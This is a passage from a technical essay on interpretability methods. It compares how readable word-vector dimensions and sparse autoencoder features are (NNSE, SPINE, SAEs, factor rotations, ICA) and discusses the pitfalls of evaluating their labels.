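These scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a version of the test in which some tokens in each passage are marked and the model has to classify whether they fit the label. The software put an average of 3.6 marks in silent passages and 1.9 in active ones. A rule that used only the number of marks in a passage and the number a silent passage gets reached 96.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and silent passages). The language models,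 which were given the labels, reached 83.8%.

The labels were still of some use. When Chen used ordinary stretches of text without such clues, one scorer's predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activity if it got the right label and at 0.01 if it got another feature's label. Chen also found no evidence that the published rankings of features are wrong. But a high score alone is weak evidence that a label is accurate unless someone has run the same test with the labels shuffled.

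### Beyond the top of the list

The five top words that represent a dimension in the test make up about 0.014% of Murphy and colleagues' vocabulary of 35,560. Most of a word's coordinates are far from the top of their dimensions, so a dimension can pass the test while nearly all of its values remain unexplained.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested weak activations as well as strong ones. They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's vectors as combinations of a few learned features. They divided the passages that activate a feature into ten groups by strength, took four passages from one group, and added an intruder, a passage that did not activate the feature. They did the human trials themselves and found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the strongest groups, compared with 20% for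 guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs.

In a second test, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different strength group. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak example among the strongest ones 51% of the time, so what a feature responds to can change with how strongly it activates. If a feature only marked whether something was present, strong and weak examples should look alike. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) similarly found that label scores fell considerably when the test used random passages instead of including the most active ones, though the learned features still scored higher than the alternatives.

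### The interpretability illusion

Even the sentences that score highest on a dimension can mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the 768 coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector for a sentence, which they call neurons. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at just one of these datasets would have had a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron meant.

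To see how general this was, two people looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or random:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were real, but they were just as common along random directions. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Shi and colleagues note that the paper gives no confidence intervals, and with samples this small the true difference between neurons and random directions could be as much as 20 percentage points either way.

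Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction in a dataset are often close to each other, so they tend to share a theme. In another dataset, the furthest sentences are in a different region and share a different theme. The readers also contributed to the illusion, since some found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others.

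Some directions kept a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues split the sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than expected by chance.

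### Controls for a claim about a dimension

When someone tests whether the 17th dimension of a set of word vectors stands for parts of a house, the first control is to run the same test on random directions in the same space. Without this control, a good result may only show that the space groups similar words together.

Learned features often score little better than random baselines. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead, and the scores were often similar to those for the trained model. The features of the random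 models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label correctly. The scores may therefore measure readability accurately without showing anything about what the model learned.

The second control is to write down the label and then test it on words that weren't used to choose it. If the 17th dimension is about houses, "corridor" and "pantry" should score high on it, and words from the middle and the negative end should have little to do with houses. Şenel and colleagues tested their category-based dimensions this way, using 60% of each category's words to build them and the other 40% to test them. For features in language models, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) varies the form of the text instead. A feature that represents particular content should respond to it in a paraphrase, in another language, and in Serbian written in either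 the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet.

Testing a dimension on a second corpus guards against the illusion. With BERT, the same model can simply process the new text. With word2vec or GloVe, new text means training new vectors, and since training leaves the axes free to rotate, the new 17th dimension may be unrelated to the old one. A fair check requires aligning the two spaces, using words other than those the claim is about, and then testing whether the same direction still picks out parts of a house.

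None of this shows that a model uses the dimension. Showing that requires changing the dimension and checking whether the output changes. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes early experiments that erased single dimensions of word vectors and measured how the probabilities of a classifier's answers changed. Some kinds of word vectors concentrated more of the useful information in single dimensions than others did. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons by checking when each neuron was active and by intervening on it. Even the labels with the highest confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

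## Sparse codes, from word vectors to sparse autoencoders

The dimension whose top words were "bathroom", "closet" and "attic" came from non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), a method that Murphy and colleagues designed to give each word a few positive values and zeros everywhere else. Many later methods, including the sparse autoencoders now trained on large language models, minimise a closely related objective.

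### Non-negative sparse embedding

NNSE starts from a table $X$ with one row $X_i$ per word. Murphy and colleagues used 35,560 words and 2,000 columns, which they had already compressed from larger tables of counts with SVD. The method looks for a dictionary $D$ of $k$ directions and a table $A$ of weights that make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_i\Big(\|X_i-A_iD\|^2+\lambda\|A_i\|_1\Big),\qquad A_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \|D_j\|\le 1$$

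The row $A_i$ is the word's new vector, and its entries are the weights on the directions in $D$. Multiplying $A_i$ by $D$ adds up the directions with those weights, so the first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (their L1 norm) multiplied by $\lambda=0.05$. Without the limit on the length of each direction $D_j$, doubling every direction and halving every weight would halve the second term and leave the rebuilt vectors unchanged.

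The L1 charge produces exact zeros. Suppose there is one direction $d$ of length 1 and a word with vector $x$. Setting the derivative of $\|x-ad\|^2+\lambda a$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$a=\max\left(0,\;x\cdot d-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda=0.05$, any word whose dot product with $d$ is below 0.025 gets a weight of exactly zero. A charge on the square of the weight would give $a=x\cdot d/(1+\lambda)$, which is smaller than the dot product but almost never zero. When the directions overlap, the best weight for one depends on the others, and a program has to search for them. (The atoms of discourse came from a similar search, but with a hard limit of five per word in place of the charge.)

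Under either condition, the axes can no longer be rotated freely. On the animal and vehicle axes, "cat" was at (1, 0), "car" at (0, 1) and "jaguar" at (1, 1), so the absolute values of their coordinates add up to 4. After a turn of 45 degrees, each word contributes 1.41, for a total of 4.24. The L1 penalty is therefore lower on the readable axes in this example, whereas SVD chose the diagonals. Non-negativity is stricter, because "cat" and "car" lie on the edges of the positive quadrant and even a tiny turn gives one of them a negative coordinate.

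In any number of dimensions, reordering the axes and flipping their signs are the only changes of axes that leave the L1 norm of every vector unchanged. Non-negativity rules out the flips. Even so, searching for $A$ and $D$ together can give different answers from different starting points.

Here are the results for three sizes, with the share of dimensions on which people found the intruder:

| Number of dimensions | 50 | 300 | 1,000 |
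|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, NNSE | 85.67% | 92.33% | 72% |
| Intruder found, SVD | 27.67% | 46.33% | 44% |
| Active dimensions per word, NNSE | 9.0 | 28.8 | 51.1 |
| Zeros in the NNSE table, as printed | 81.94% | 90.39% | 99.95% |

The last figure must be a mistake. If a word uses 51.1 of 1,000 dimensions, 94.9% of its entries are zero, and the paper's average of 1,818 words per dimension gives the same percentage. The other two columns are consistent.

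The most readable version of NNSE was not the most useful one. Murphy and colleagues tested the SVD and NNSE vectors on sorting nouns into classes, matching human similarity ratings and picking synonyms from an English exam. SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions. NNSE was far behind at small sizes but kept improving as dimensions were added. They concluded that it needs at least 1,000 to perform well, although an initial comparison at 300 had the two methods about level. At their best sizes, the methods were close on these tests and in predicting brain scans of people thinking about everyday objects. The NNSE version that matches SVD on these tasks scored 72% on the intrusion test, still far better than SVD.

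And "pear", whose largest SVD coordinate was on a dimension about "action", "records" and "government"? These are its five largest weights in NNSE:

| Weight | Top words of the dimension |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | raspberry, peach, pear, mango, melon |
| 0.25 | peaches, apricots, pears, cherries, blueberries |
| 0.10 | birch, fir, spruce, pine, elm |
| 0.08 | kreme, pillsbury, falafel, brownie, pretzel |
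| 0.07 | patties, slices, cubes, tacos, wedges |

A reader can see that a pear is a fruit, has something to do with trees and is eaten by people. But the dimensions are groups of words rather than properties such as "sweet" or "has a stalk". The first two groups also differ mainly in grammatical number, so the method used two dimensions for fruit.

### Recoding finished vectors

NNSE needs a table of counts or something derived from one. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, showed that one can start from vectors somebody else has already trained. For each dense vector $x_i$ they look for a sparse code $a_i$, minimising

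$$\sum_i\Big(\|x_i-Da_i\|^2+\lambda\|a_i\|_1\Big)+\tau\|D\|^2$$

The last term penalizes large values in the dictionary and serves the same purpose as the length limit in NNSE. In the main version, the weights can be negative. "Overcomplete" means that the code is longer than the original vector. For GloVe and skip-gram, the code had 3,000 entries instead of 300, and 91 to 92% of them were zero. That leaves about 240 to 270 nonzero entries per word, nearly as many as in the dense vector, so each word's description is still long.

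For the human test, they took the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of four sets of vectors and showed judges four top words and an intruder. Average accuracy rose from 57% to 71%. (The paper's text calls these figures agreement between the judges, but its table lists them as accuracy. Agreement rose from 70 to 77.)

The sparse codes also did better on tasks, by an average of 4.2 points across seven tests and four sets of vectors. They did worse only on SimLex-999, where the correlation with human ratings fell from 43.6 to 41.7 for skip-gram and slightly for one other set. Some of the gain probably comes from the codes' length, since a classifier with 3,000 inputs has ten times as many weights to adjust as one with 300. The benefit for GloVe grew steadily as the codes lengthened, up to 3,000 inputs. Two simpler methods, which made the vectors sparse without changing their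 length, lowered the average score by one to two points.

*SPINE* replaced the search with an autoencoder, a network that turns its input into a code and then tries to rebuild the input from it:

$$z=f(xW_e+b_e),\qquad \tilde x=zW_o+b_o$$

The function $f$ replaces negative numbers with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Training adds some random noise to the input and minimises three terms, here for $n$ words:

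$$\frac1n\sum_x\|x-\tilde x\|^2+\sum_h\max(0,\rho_h-\rho^*)^2+\frac1n\sum_x\sum_h z_h(1-z_h)$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vectors. The second penalizes a dimension $h$ only if $\rho_h$, its average value over the vocabulary, exceeds $\rho^*=0.15$. A dimension could avoid this penalty without being sparse by having the value 0.15 for every word. The third term prevents this by adding a penalty of $z(1-z)$ for each word, where $z$ is the dimension's value for that word. This penalty is zero only when $z$ is 0 or 1. A constant value of 0.15 would therefore add 0.1275 per word, while a value of 1 for 15% of the words and 0 for the rest would add nothing.

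The codes had 1,000 dimensions. In the human test, three people looked at four top words and an intruder, so blind guessing by one person would be right 20% of the time. The table also includes codes made with Faruqui and colleagues' method at the same length:

| | GloVe | Faruqui method | SPINE | word2vec | Faruqui method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found (%) | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |
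| Word similarity (correlation × 100) | 66.82 | 66.77 | 64.77 | 68.42 | 63.73 | 62.79 |
| Type of question (%) | 82.80 | 89.20 | 88.20 | 88.40 | 91.80 | 92.40 |
| Sentiment (%) | 71.37 | 71.83 | 72.44 | 73.50 | 74.01 | 72.71 |
| Grouping words in a phrase (%) | 73.11 | 70.28 | 74.85 | 78.13 | 72.19 | 75.41 |

The sparse codes were much more readable, but they did worse on word similarity, which compares vectors directly, and in some of the word2vec results. Classifiers often did better with the sparse codes. Codes with 2,000 or more dimensions were even more readable but did much worse on tasks, while codes with 500 were less readable. NNSE became less readable when it went from 300 to 1,000 dimensions, so a bigger dictionary is not always easier to read.

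The comparison with the earlier method is a bit uneven because the SPINE team chose their settings using an automatic measure of how coherent the top words are, while Faruqui and colleagues had chosen theirs to do well on word similarity.

### Existing words as the dictionary

With all three methods somebody still has to look at the top words of each dimension and think of a name. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, avoided this by not learning a dictionary at all. The directions are the vectors of 3,000 existing words, so every dimension comes with a label, and each word's code reads as an equation. This is part of the one for "carbon":

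$$\text{carbon}\approx 0.79\,\text{nitrogen}+0.30\,\text{fossil}+0.13\,\text{wood}+0.11\,\text{global}+0.07\,\text{greenhouse}+\dots$$

The 3,000 words are common nouns, verbs and adjectives that a program picked to cover the vocabulary without too much overlap. Templeton added eleven directions for grammar and style, such as the average vector of all nouns and the average difference between singular and plural. Without them, each word in the dictionary would carry some grammar along with its meaning. The method removes these grammatical components from a word's vector, then finds the remaining weights by minimizing the same squared error and L1 penalty as before.

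People found the intruder on 80% of the dimensions, and on 84% when they also saw the label. The figures were 77% for Faruqui and colleagues' codes and 31% for the original fastText vectors. The labels aren't always accurate. The dimension called "shall" has "henceforth", "herein" and "hereafter" near its top, so it seems to measure a legal or old-fashioned tone. Weights can also be negative. The equation for "tornado" contains "hurricane" (0.72) and "tractor" (0.23) but also "opium" (−0.097), although a lack of opium is presumably not part of what people mean by "tornado".

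On analogies, accuracy fell from 88% with the original vectors to 20% with sparse codes that had about 20 active entries per word. Dense vectors rebuilt from these codes scored 33%, so most of the drop came from information that the codes had lost. Codes with 127 active entries per word scored 50%, or 83% after rebuilding. On movie reviews, the sparse codes beat the original vectors (the sparser version scored 86.5%, the original vectors 85.4%), because a classifier can use an entry for "dreadful" or "fabulous" directly as an input.

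Faruqui and colleagues' method has scored 71%, 28%, 42% and 77% on versions of the intrusion test. The starting vectors, settings and choice of dimensions differed between these tests, and Templeton also removed rare and capitalised words from the lists. Intrusion scores are therefore only comparable within one paper.

### The same method inside a transformer

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, applied non-negative sparse coding to the vectors inside BERT-base, following the work on word vectors, which they cite. They learned a single dictionary for all its layers. Since each layer adds to the vector it receives, a direction that appears early should still be present in later layers.

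One of their directions responds to "left". At the bottom of the network, its strongest examples include a left hand, a left halfback and people who left. By layer 4, all of them use "left" in the sense of leaving. Yun and colleagues tested this on occurrences of "left" from a corpus with hand-labelled parts of speech, using only the strength of the direction's response to predict whether each was a verb. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5, against 96.3 for a BERT trained to label parts of speech and 94.1 for an older tagger. The comparison slightly favours the direction, because they had picked it for this word and fitted the cut-off on labelled examples of it. Still, this one number separates the two uses almost perfectly, while none of BERT's own coordinates had a recognisable meaning.

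Other directions respond to patterns that static word vectors cannot record. One responds to measurements followed by a conversion, as in "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples fitted this pattern at layer 4 or 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. Another responds to strings of adjectives. Its value was 9.5 for a review that called an album exhilarating, ecstatic and thrilling. The value fell to 8.2 when the researchers swapped in negative adjectives and 6.2 with neutral ones, and it was 0 for an unrelated sentence with quotation marks. The direction evidently responds to praise as well as to the string of adjectives, which a glance at the top examples would not have shown.

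Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) took over from this kind of search in 2023. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained one on a transformer with a single layer. They split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, according to the short summary in Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported similar work at about the same time. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with Templeton as first author, then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. For a vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

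$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $w_i$ is the set of weights that detects it, and $b_i$ and $b$ are learned constants. The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active for any one token. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to pictures of it, although the training used only text.

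Most of the mathematics is the same as in 2012: a squared error, an L1 penalty on nonnegative weights, and a way to prevent longer directions from reducing the penalty by allowing smaller weights. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that multiplying each weight by the length of its direction, as above, has the same best solutions (apart from scaling) as fixing every length at 1. Unlike NNSE, sparse autoencoders have an encoder, as SPINE already did. If all the directions were at right angles, the best weight for each would be the same as for a single direction, $\max(0,x\cdot d-\lambda/2)$, which is the encoder's ReLU with $w_i=d_i$ and $b_i=-\lambda/2$. With millions of overlapping directions, one such step can only approximate the best code.

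The word-vector methods trained on one vector per word (15,000 for SPINE), while an SAE trains on a new vector for every token in a large body of text. Its features can therefore represent things in a passage, such as sarcasm or an error in code. Encoding takes little compute, which made dictionaries of millions of features practical. The biggest difference is that a language model can keep running after researchers alter one of its vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that strengthening or weakening features changed the model's output in ways that matched their labels. Researchers have since trained SAEs on sentence embeddings too.

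### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a dictionary describes what is in a model, training the autoencoder twice should produce the same dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello tested this in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) on Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768-dimensional vectors. They used the popular TopK design, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the largest values, here 40 of 4,096. They then matched features from different runs by cosine similarity.

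The average cosine between partners was 0.813, an angle of about 36 degrees. Random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so the runs had found much of the same structure. The codes agreed less well. For the same token, 39.8% of the features active in either run were active in both, or about 23 shared features out of 40.

Even with identical dictionaries, two autoencoders can give the same word vector different codes. Take the directions for "cat", (1, 0), and "car", (0, 1), and add a third along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 1) is then two parts "cat" and one part "car", or one part "cat" and 1.41 parts diagonal. Both codes are exact and both use two features, so a TopK autoencoder's training objective does not favour either. (An L1 penalty would favour the second, 2.41 against 3.) Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any encoder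 has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features. Templeton had already warned that similar word vectors can get very different sparse codes.

Allowing negative values raised the overlap between codes from 39.8% to 63.1% but slightly increased the error. The overlap rose because features that can only be positive often come in opposite pairs, and one signed feature can replace each pair. This complicates the approach that began with NNSE, in which non-negativity was meant to make dimensions readable. A more elaborate encoder, combined with other changes, raised the overlap to 99.7% on artificial data with a known dictionary, but the same combination gave 37.5% on Pythia, no better than the standard design.

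One possible reply is that the runs differ only in how they divide something that both capture correctly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that if a concept is a curved surface, there are many equally valid ways to cover it with patches. Nelson and colleagues would answer that two different accounts of a model's mechanism can't both be true. Both points seem right, but they concern different claims. Any good covering is enough to describe the surface, but a feature presented as a part of the model should at least reappear in the next run.

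### Splitting and absorption

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate features for digits, letters and encoded ordinary text. David Chanin and colleagues found a related problem called absorption. For example, a feature for words starting with S can fail to respond to "short" because a narrower feature for that word responds instead.

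It would be natural to conclude that the model itself has no general concept of base64 or of words starting with S. Dorrell shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a model represents "dog" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the dog is a labrador, so that a labrador is (1, 1). Here are two dictionaries that rebuild every vector exactly:

| | Features | Code for another dog | Code for a labrador | L1 charge for a labrador |
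|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the model | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| With absorption | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second gives a lower training loss, so training favours it, and the "dog" feature does not activate for labradors. This works because every labrador is a dog, so the pure labrador direction never occurs alone. Dorrell proves that the best dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another one is. An SAE trained on GPT-2 fitted this prediction. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 features broke the rule on the kind of text used in training, though some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

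The splitting has no natural stopping point. Whenever two features are active for the same vector, replacing them with one that points straight at that vector would lower the L1 penalty, as the diagonal did for "jaguar". With enough features, the best dictionary has one for each separate direction in which the data lie. The number of features is therefore chosen by the researcher and is little evidence of how many concepts a model has. NNSE behaved similarly, with 6,422 words per dimension when it had 50 dimensions and 1,818 when it had 1,000.

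Dorrell's proofs apply to an ideal dictionary with an L1 penalty, and they don't cover the effects of real encoders or the TopK design. A feature produced by splitting can still have an accurate label, such as "digits in base64". Absorption is worse for anyone who relies on the label, because the top examples of the "starts with S" feature would all start with S and wouldn't reveal that the feature misses "short".

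### Concepts that are not straight lines

Besides the circle formed by the days of the week, Bhalla and colleagues found curves in Llama-3.1-8B for years, ages, temperatures and colours. When they moved a vector step by step from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

An SAE can describe such a shape in two ways. It can use a small, fixed group of features that together span the space containing the curve, with values that change gradually along it. Or it can give each stretch of the curve its own feature, so that one responds to Monday and another to Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found a mixture of the two, in which many overlapping features jointly represented the curve. For calendar years, for example, some features responded to years with the same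 last digit, while others responded to years in the same decade. Someone who looked at one of these features might label it "years ending in 7" without learning that the model represents years along a timeline.

The shape isn't lost, because an SAE that rebuilds the vectors well has to preserve it. The question is how to find the features that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues record for each feature $i$ whether it is active ($s_i=1$) or not ($s_i=-1$), and fit a model from physics to the pattern:

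$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The $h_i$ account for how often each feature is active. The couplings $J_{ij}$ are positive for features that tend to be active together and negative for those that exclude each other, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" would. Groups of features with strong couplings of either sign are candidates for a single shape. Grouping features this way recovered temperature, colours and political leaning, and also found a group concerned with the uncertainty of scientific measurements. Grouping them by the cosine between their directions did not work. Because many features belong to more than one shape, Bhalla and colleagues recommend the method only as a workaround until there are tools designed to find shapes from the start.

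### What the code leaves out

A sparse code only approximates the original vector, so any interpretation of the code misses whatever it leaves out. The SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's vectors, leaving out up to 35%. Such a loss can matter a lot, since word analogies mostly failed even with vectors rebuilt from their sparse codes.

Dorrell's analysis suggests that the missing part is not just noise, because a dictionary can be the best of its size and still omit a genuine concept, as long as that concept varies widely whether or not the existing features are active. A feature that an SAE lacks may therefore still be in the model.

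Larger dictionaries reduce the error, with diminishing returns. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 35% of the features in the 4-million-feature dictionary and 65% in the 34-million-feature dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 2.7 million and 11.7 million working features, so making the dictionary eight times larger gave only about four times as many working features.

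A more elaborate encoder also helps. The one Nelson and colleagues tried on Pythia cut the squared error from 0.166 to 0.148 with the same number of features. When they put the rebuilt vectors back into the model, its loss in predicting text was 3.906, compared with 3.974 for the standard design. But different runs of this version shared only 37.5% of their active features, so a smaller error does not guarantee that another run would find the same ones.

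## Rotating the axes

Unlike a sparse code, a rotation keeps all the information in the original vector. It preserves the number of dimensions and every distance between words, and changes only the axes. Training does not determine the direction of the axes, so new ones can be chosen without making the embedding worse. Psychologists have chosen axes to be easy to interpret since at least the 1940s.

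### A method from questionnaires

Park and colleagues borrowed their method from factor analysis, which psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire measures what they meant it to. Suppose some questions ask students how well prepared they feel to solve engineering problems, and others ask how interesting they find engineering. Factor analysis gives each question a value on a few underlying factors, much as an embedding gives each word a value on 300 dimensions. These are four of the six questions in the example that Park and colleagues reprint:

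| Question | Factors 1 and 2 before rotation | Factors 1 and 2 after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared to define what the problem is | 0.76, −0.39 | 0.83, 0.15 |
| Prepared to think up solutions | 0.78, −0.39 | 0.86, 0.16 |
| Finds many engineering topics interesting | 0.63, 0.52 | 0.19, 0.79 |
| Is fascinated by engineering | 0.67, 0.63 | 0.16, 0.91 |

Before the rotation, every question has a large value on factor 1, and factor 2 contrasts the two kinds of question. After the rotation, factor 1 measures preparation and factor 2 measures interest. The psychologist Louis Thurstone called this pattern simple structure, meaning that each question has large values on few factors and each factor has large values for few questions.

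For word vectors, the rows of the table are words. A rotation turns the table $A$ into $\Lambda=AT$, and a program searches for the matrix $T$ that makes the Crawford-Ferguson criterion as small as possible:

$$f(\Lambda)=(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2+\kappa\sum_j\sum_i\sum_{l\neq i}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

Here $\lambda_{ij}$ is the value of word $i$ on axis $j$. The first term grows when one word has large values on two axes, and the second grows when two words have large values on the same axis. $\kappa$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. Psychologists call the common choices quartimax ($\kappa=0$), varimax ($\kappa$ is one divided by the number of words), parsimax ($\kappa$ is about 0.001 for the vocabulary of Park and colleagues) and factor parsimony ($\kappa=1$).

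For example, if "cat" is at (1, 0), "car" at (0, 1) and "jaguar" at (1, 1), the criterion with $\kappa=0$ gives the animal and vehicle axes a score of 2, all of it from "jaguar", and the diagonal axes a score of 1. Lower scores are better, so the criterion makes the same unhelpful choice as SVD. With three words like "cat" and three like "car", the animal and vehicle axes still score 2 but the diagonal axes score 3, so the criterion chooses the animal and vehicle axes. SVD would still choose the diagonals, however many such words we added in equal numbers, because "jaguar" makes the variance largest along a diagonal.

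The rotation can be orthogonal, which keeps the axes at right angles ($T^{T}T=I$), or oblique, which doesn't. Oblique axes might suit properties that tend to occur together, but an oblique rotation changes the cosines between words, so it isn't strictly a rotation.

### What rotation did to skip-gram

Park and colleagues trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and tried all four values of $\kappa$ in both versions. They scored the results with the distance ratio, which is high when the top words of a dimension are closer to each other than to an intruder. Some of the scores:

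| | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Parsimax, orthogonal | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Varimax, orthogonal | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Factor parsimony, orthogonal | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| Varimax, oblique | 1.398 | 1.222 |
| Sparse codes, 3,000 dimensions | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Sparse codes, non-negative | 1.081 | 1.074 |

After the parsimax rotation, the top words of each dimension were generally more closely related. In the original skip-gram vectors, randomly chosen dimensions had top words such as "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic" and "money, toured, season, announced, banned". In the rotated vectors, randomly chosen dimensions had top words such as "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet", "receptors, receptor, neurons, apoptosis, neuronal" and "that, which, when, where, but".

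The two ends of a rotated dimension were generally both somewhat readable, but seldom both highly readable. In some dimensions, the two ends held words that follow one another in text, such as "depends, depend, rely" at one end and "on, upon, onto" at the other. Park and colleagues found that the end with the larger values was usually clearer. When they scored only that end of each dimension, the ratio for parsimax rose to 2.442.

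The orthogonal rotations barely affected task performance. The correlation with human similarity ratings stayed at 0.374, and accuracy on analogies stayed at 66.8% for questions about meaning and 65.2% for questions about grammar, because both tests use only dot products and lengths, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Rotation can affect some classifiers, such as random forests, which split the data on one coordinate at a time, but classification accuracy changed by a percentage point or less in either direction. The oblique rotations did change the cosines, and the oblique version of varimax raised the similarity score to 0.422 and lowered accuracy on grammatical analogies to 62.4%. Stretching the axes can raise or lower such scores without changing what the vectors encode, so neither change is strong evidence that the embeddings got better or worse.

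### Why sparse vectors scored so low

At the bottom of the table, the sparse codes of Faruqui and colleagues score below the dense vectors they were made from, and close to what random numbers would get. This is odd because people had judged the same kind of code to be more readable than dense vectors, both in the original test and in the one for SPINE.

The cause is probably the measure. An orthogonal rotation leaves all distances between words unchanged, so the ratio can rise only if the new axes have more closely related words at the top, and 1.258 can be fairly compared with 1.596. A sparse code also changes the distances. Two words that share few active dimensions have a cosine near zero even if they are related, and similar words can get quite different codes. Suppose the top words of a sparse dimension have an average cosine of 0.1 with each other and 0 with the intruder. The ratio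 is then 1/0.9, or 1.11. If the same words had cosines of 0.5 and 0.1 in the dense space, the ratio would be 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, even though a person would see the same list of words in both cases.

The evaluations also covered different dimensions, as Faruqui and colleagues showed their judges the 25 with the highest variance, while Park and colleagues averaged over all 3,000. So the table is good evidence that rotation helps, but not that it beats sparse coding, especially since Park and colleagues had no people judge either method.

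### Looking for the opposite of a bell curve

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses the axes by a different rule. Engineers developed it to separate mixed signals, such as a recording of several people talking at once. For word vectors, it has three steps:

1. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average.
2. Whiten them. Find the principal components (the directions of greatest variation, which SVD finds for centred data) and divide the values along each by their standard deviation, so that the values on any axis have a variance of 1 and no two axes are correlated.
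3. Rotate the whitened vectors until the values along each axis look as little like a bell curve as possible.

The third step relies on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent quantities looks more like a bell curve than each one does. Suppose a feature such as "has to do with cricket" is 1 for one word in a hundred and 0 for the rest. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, which is 0 for a bell curve) is 95. An equally weighted sum of $n$ such independent features has an excess kurtosis of $95/n$, which for 300 features is about 0.3. An axis with high excess kurtosis is therefore likely to be close to a single feature.

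Principal component analysis (PCA) can't find the axes that match single features, because it uses only variances and correlations. After whitening, every direction has the same variance and any rotation leaves the axes uncorrelated, so these quantities can't distinguish one set of axes from another. The information needed to pick out single features is in the shape of the distribution beyond its variances and correlations.

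The gap shows up in tests. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared four ways of turning the same whitened skip-gram vectors. Whitening without any rotation had a distance ratio of 1.04, principal components 1.13, varimax 1.26 and ICA 1.57. (They used straight-line distances and a much smaller corpus, so these figures aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues.)

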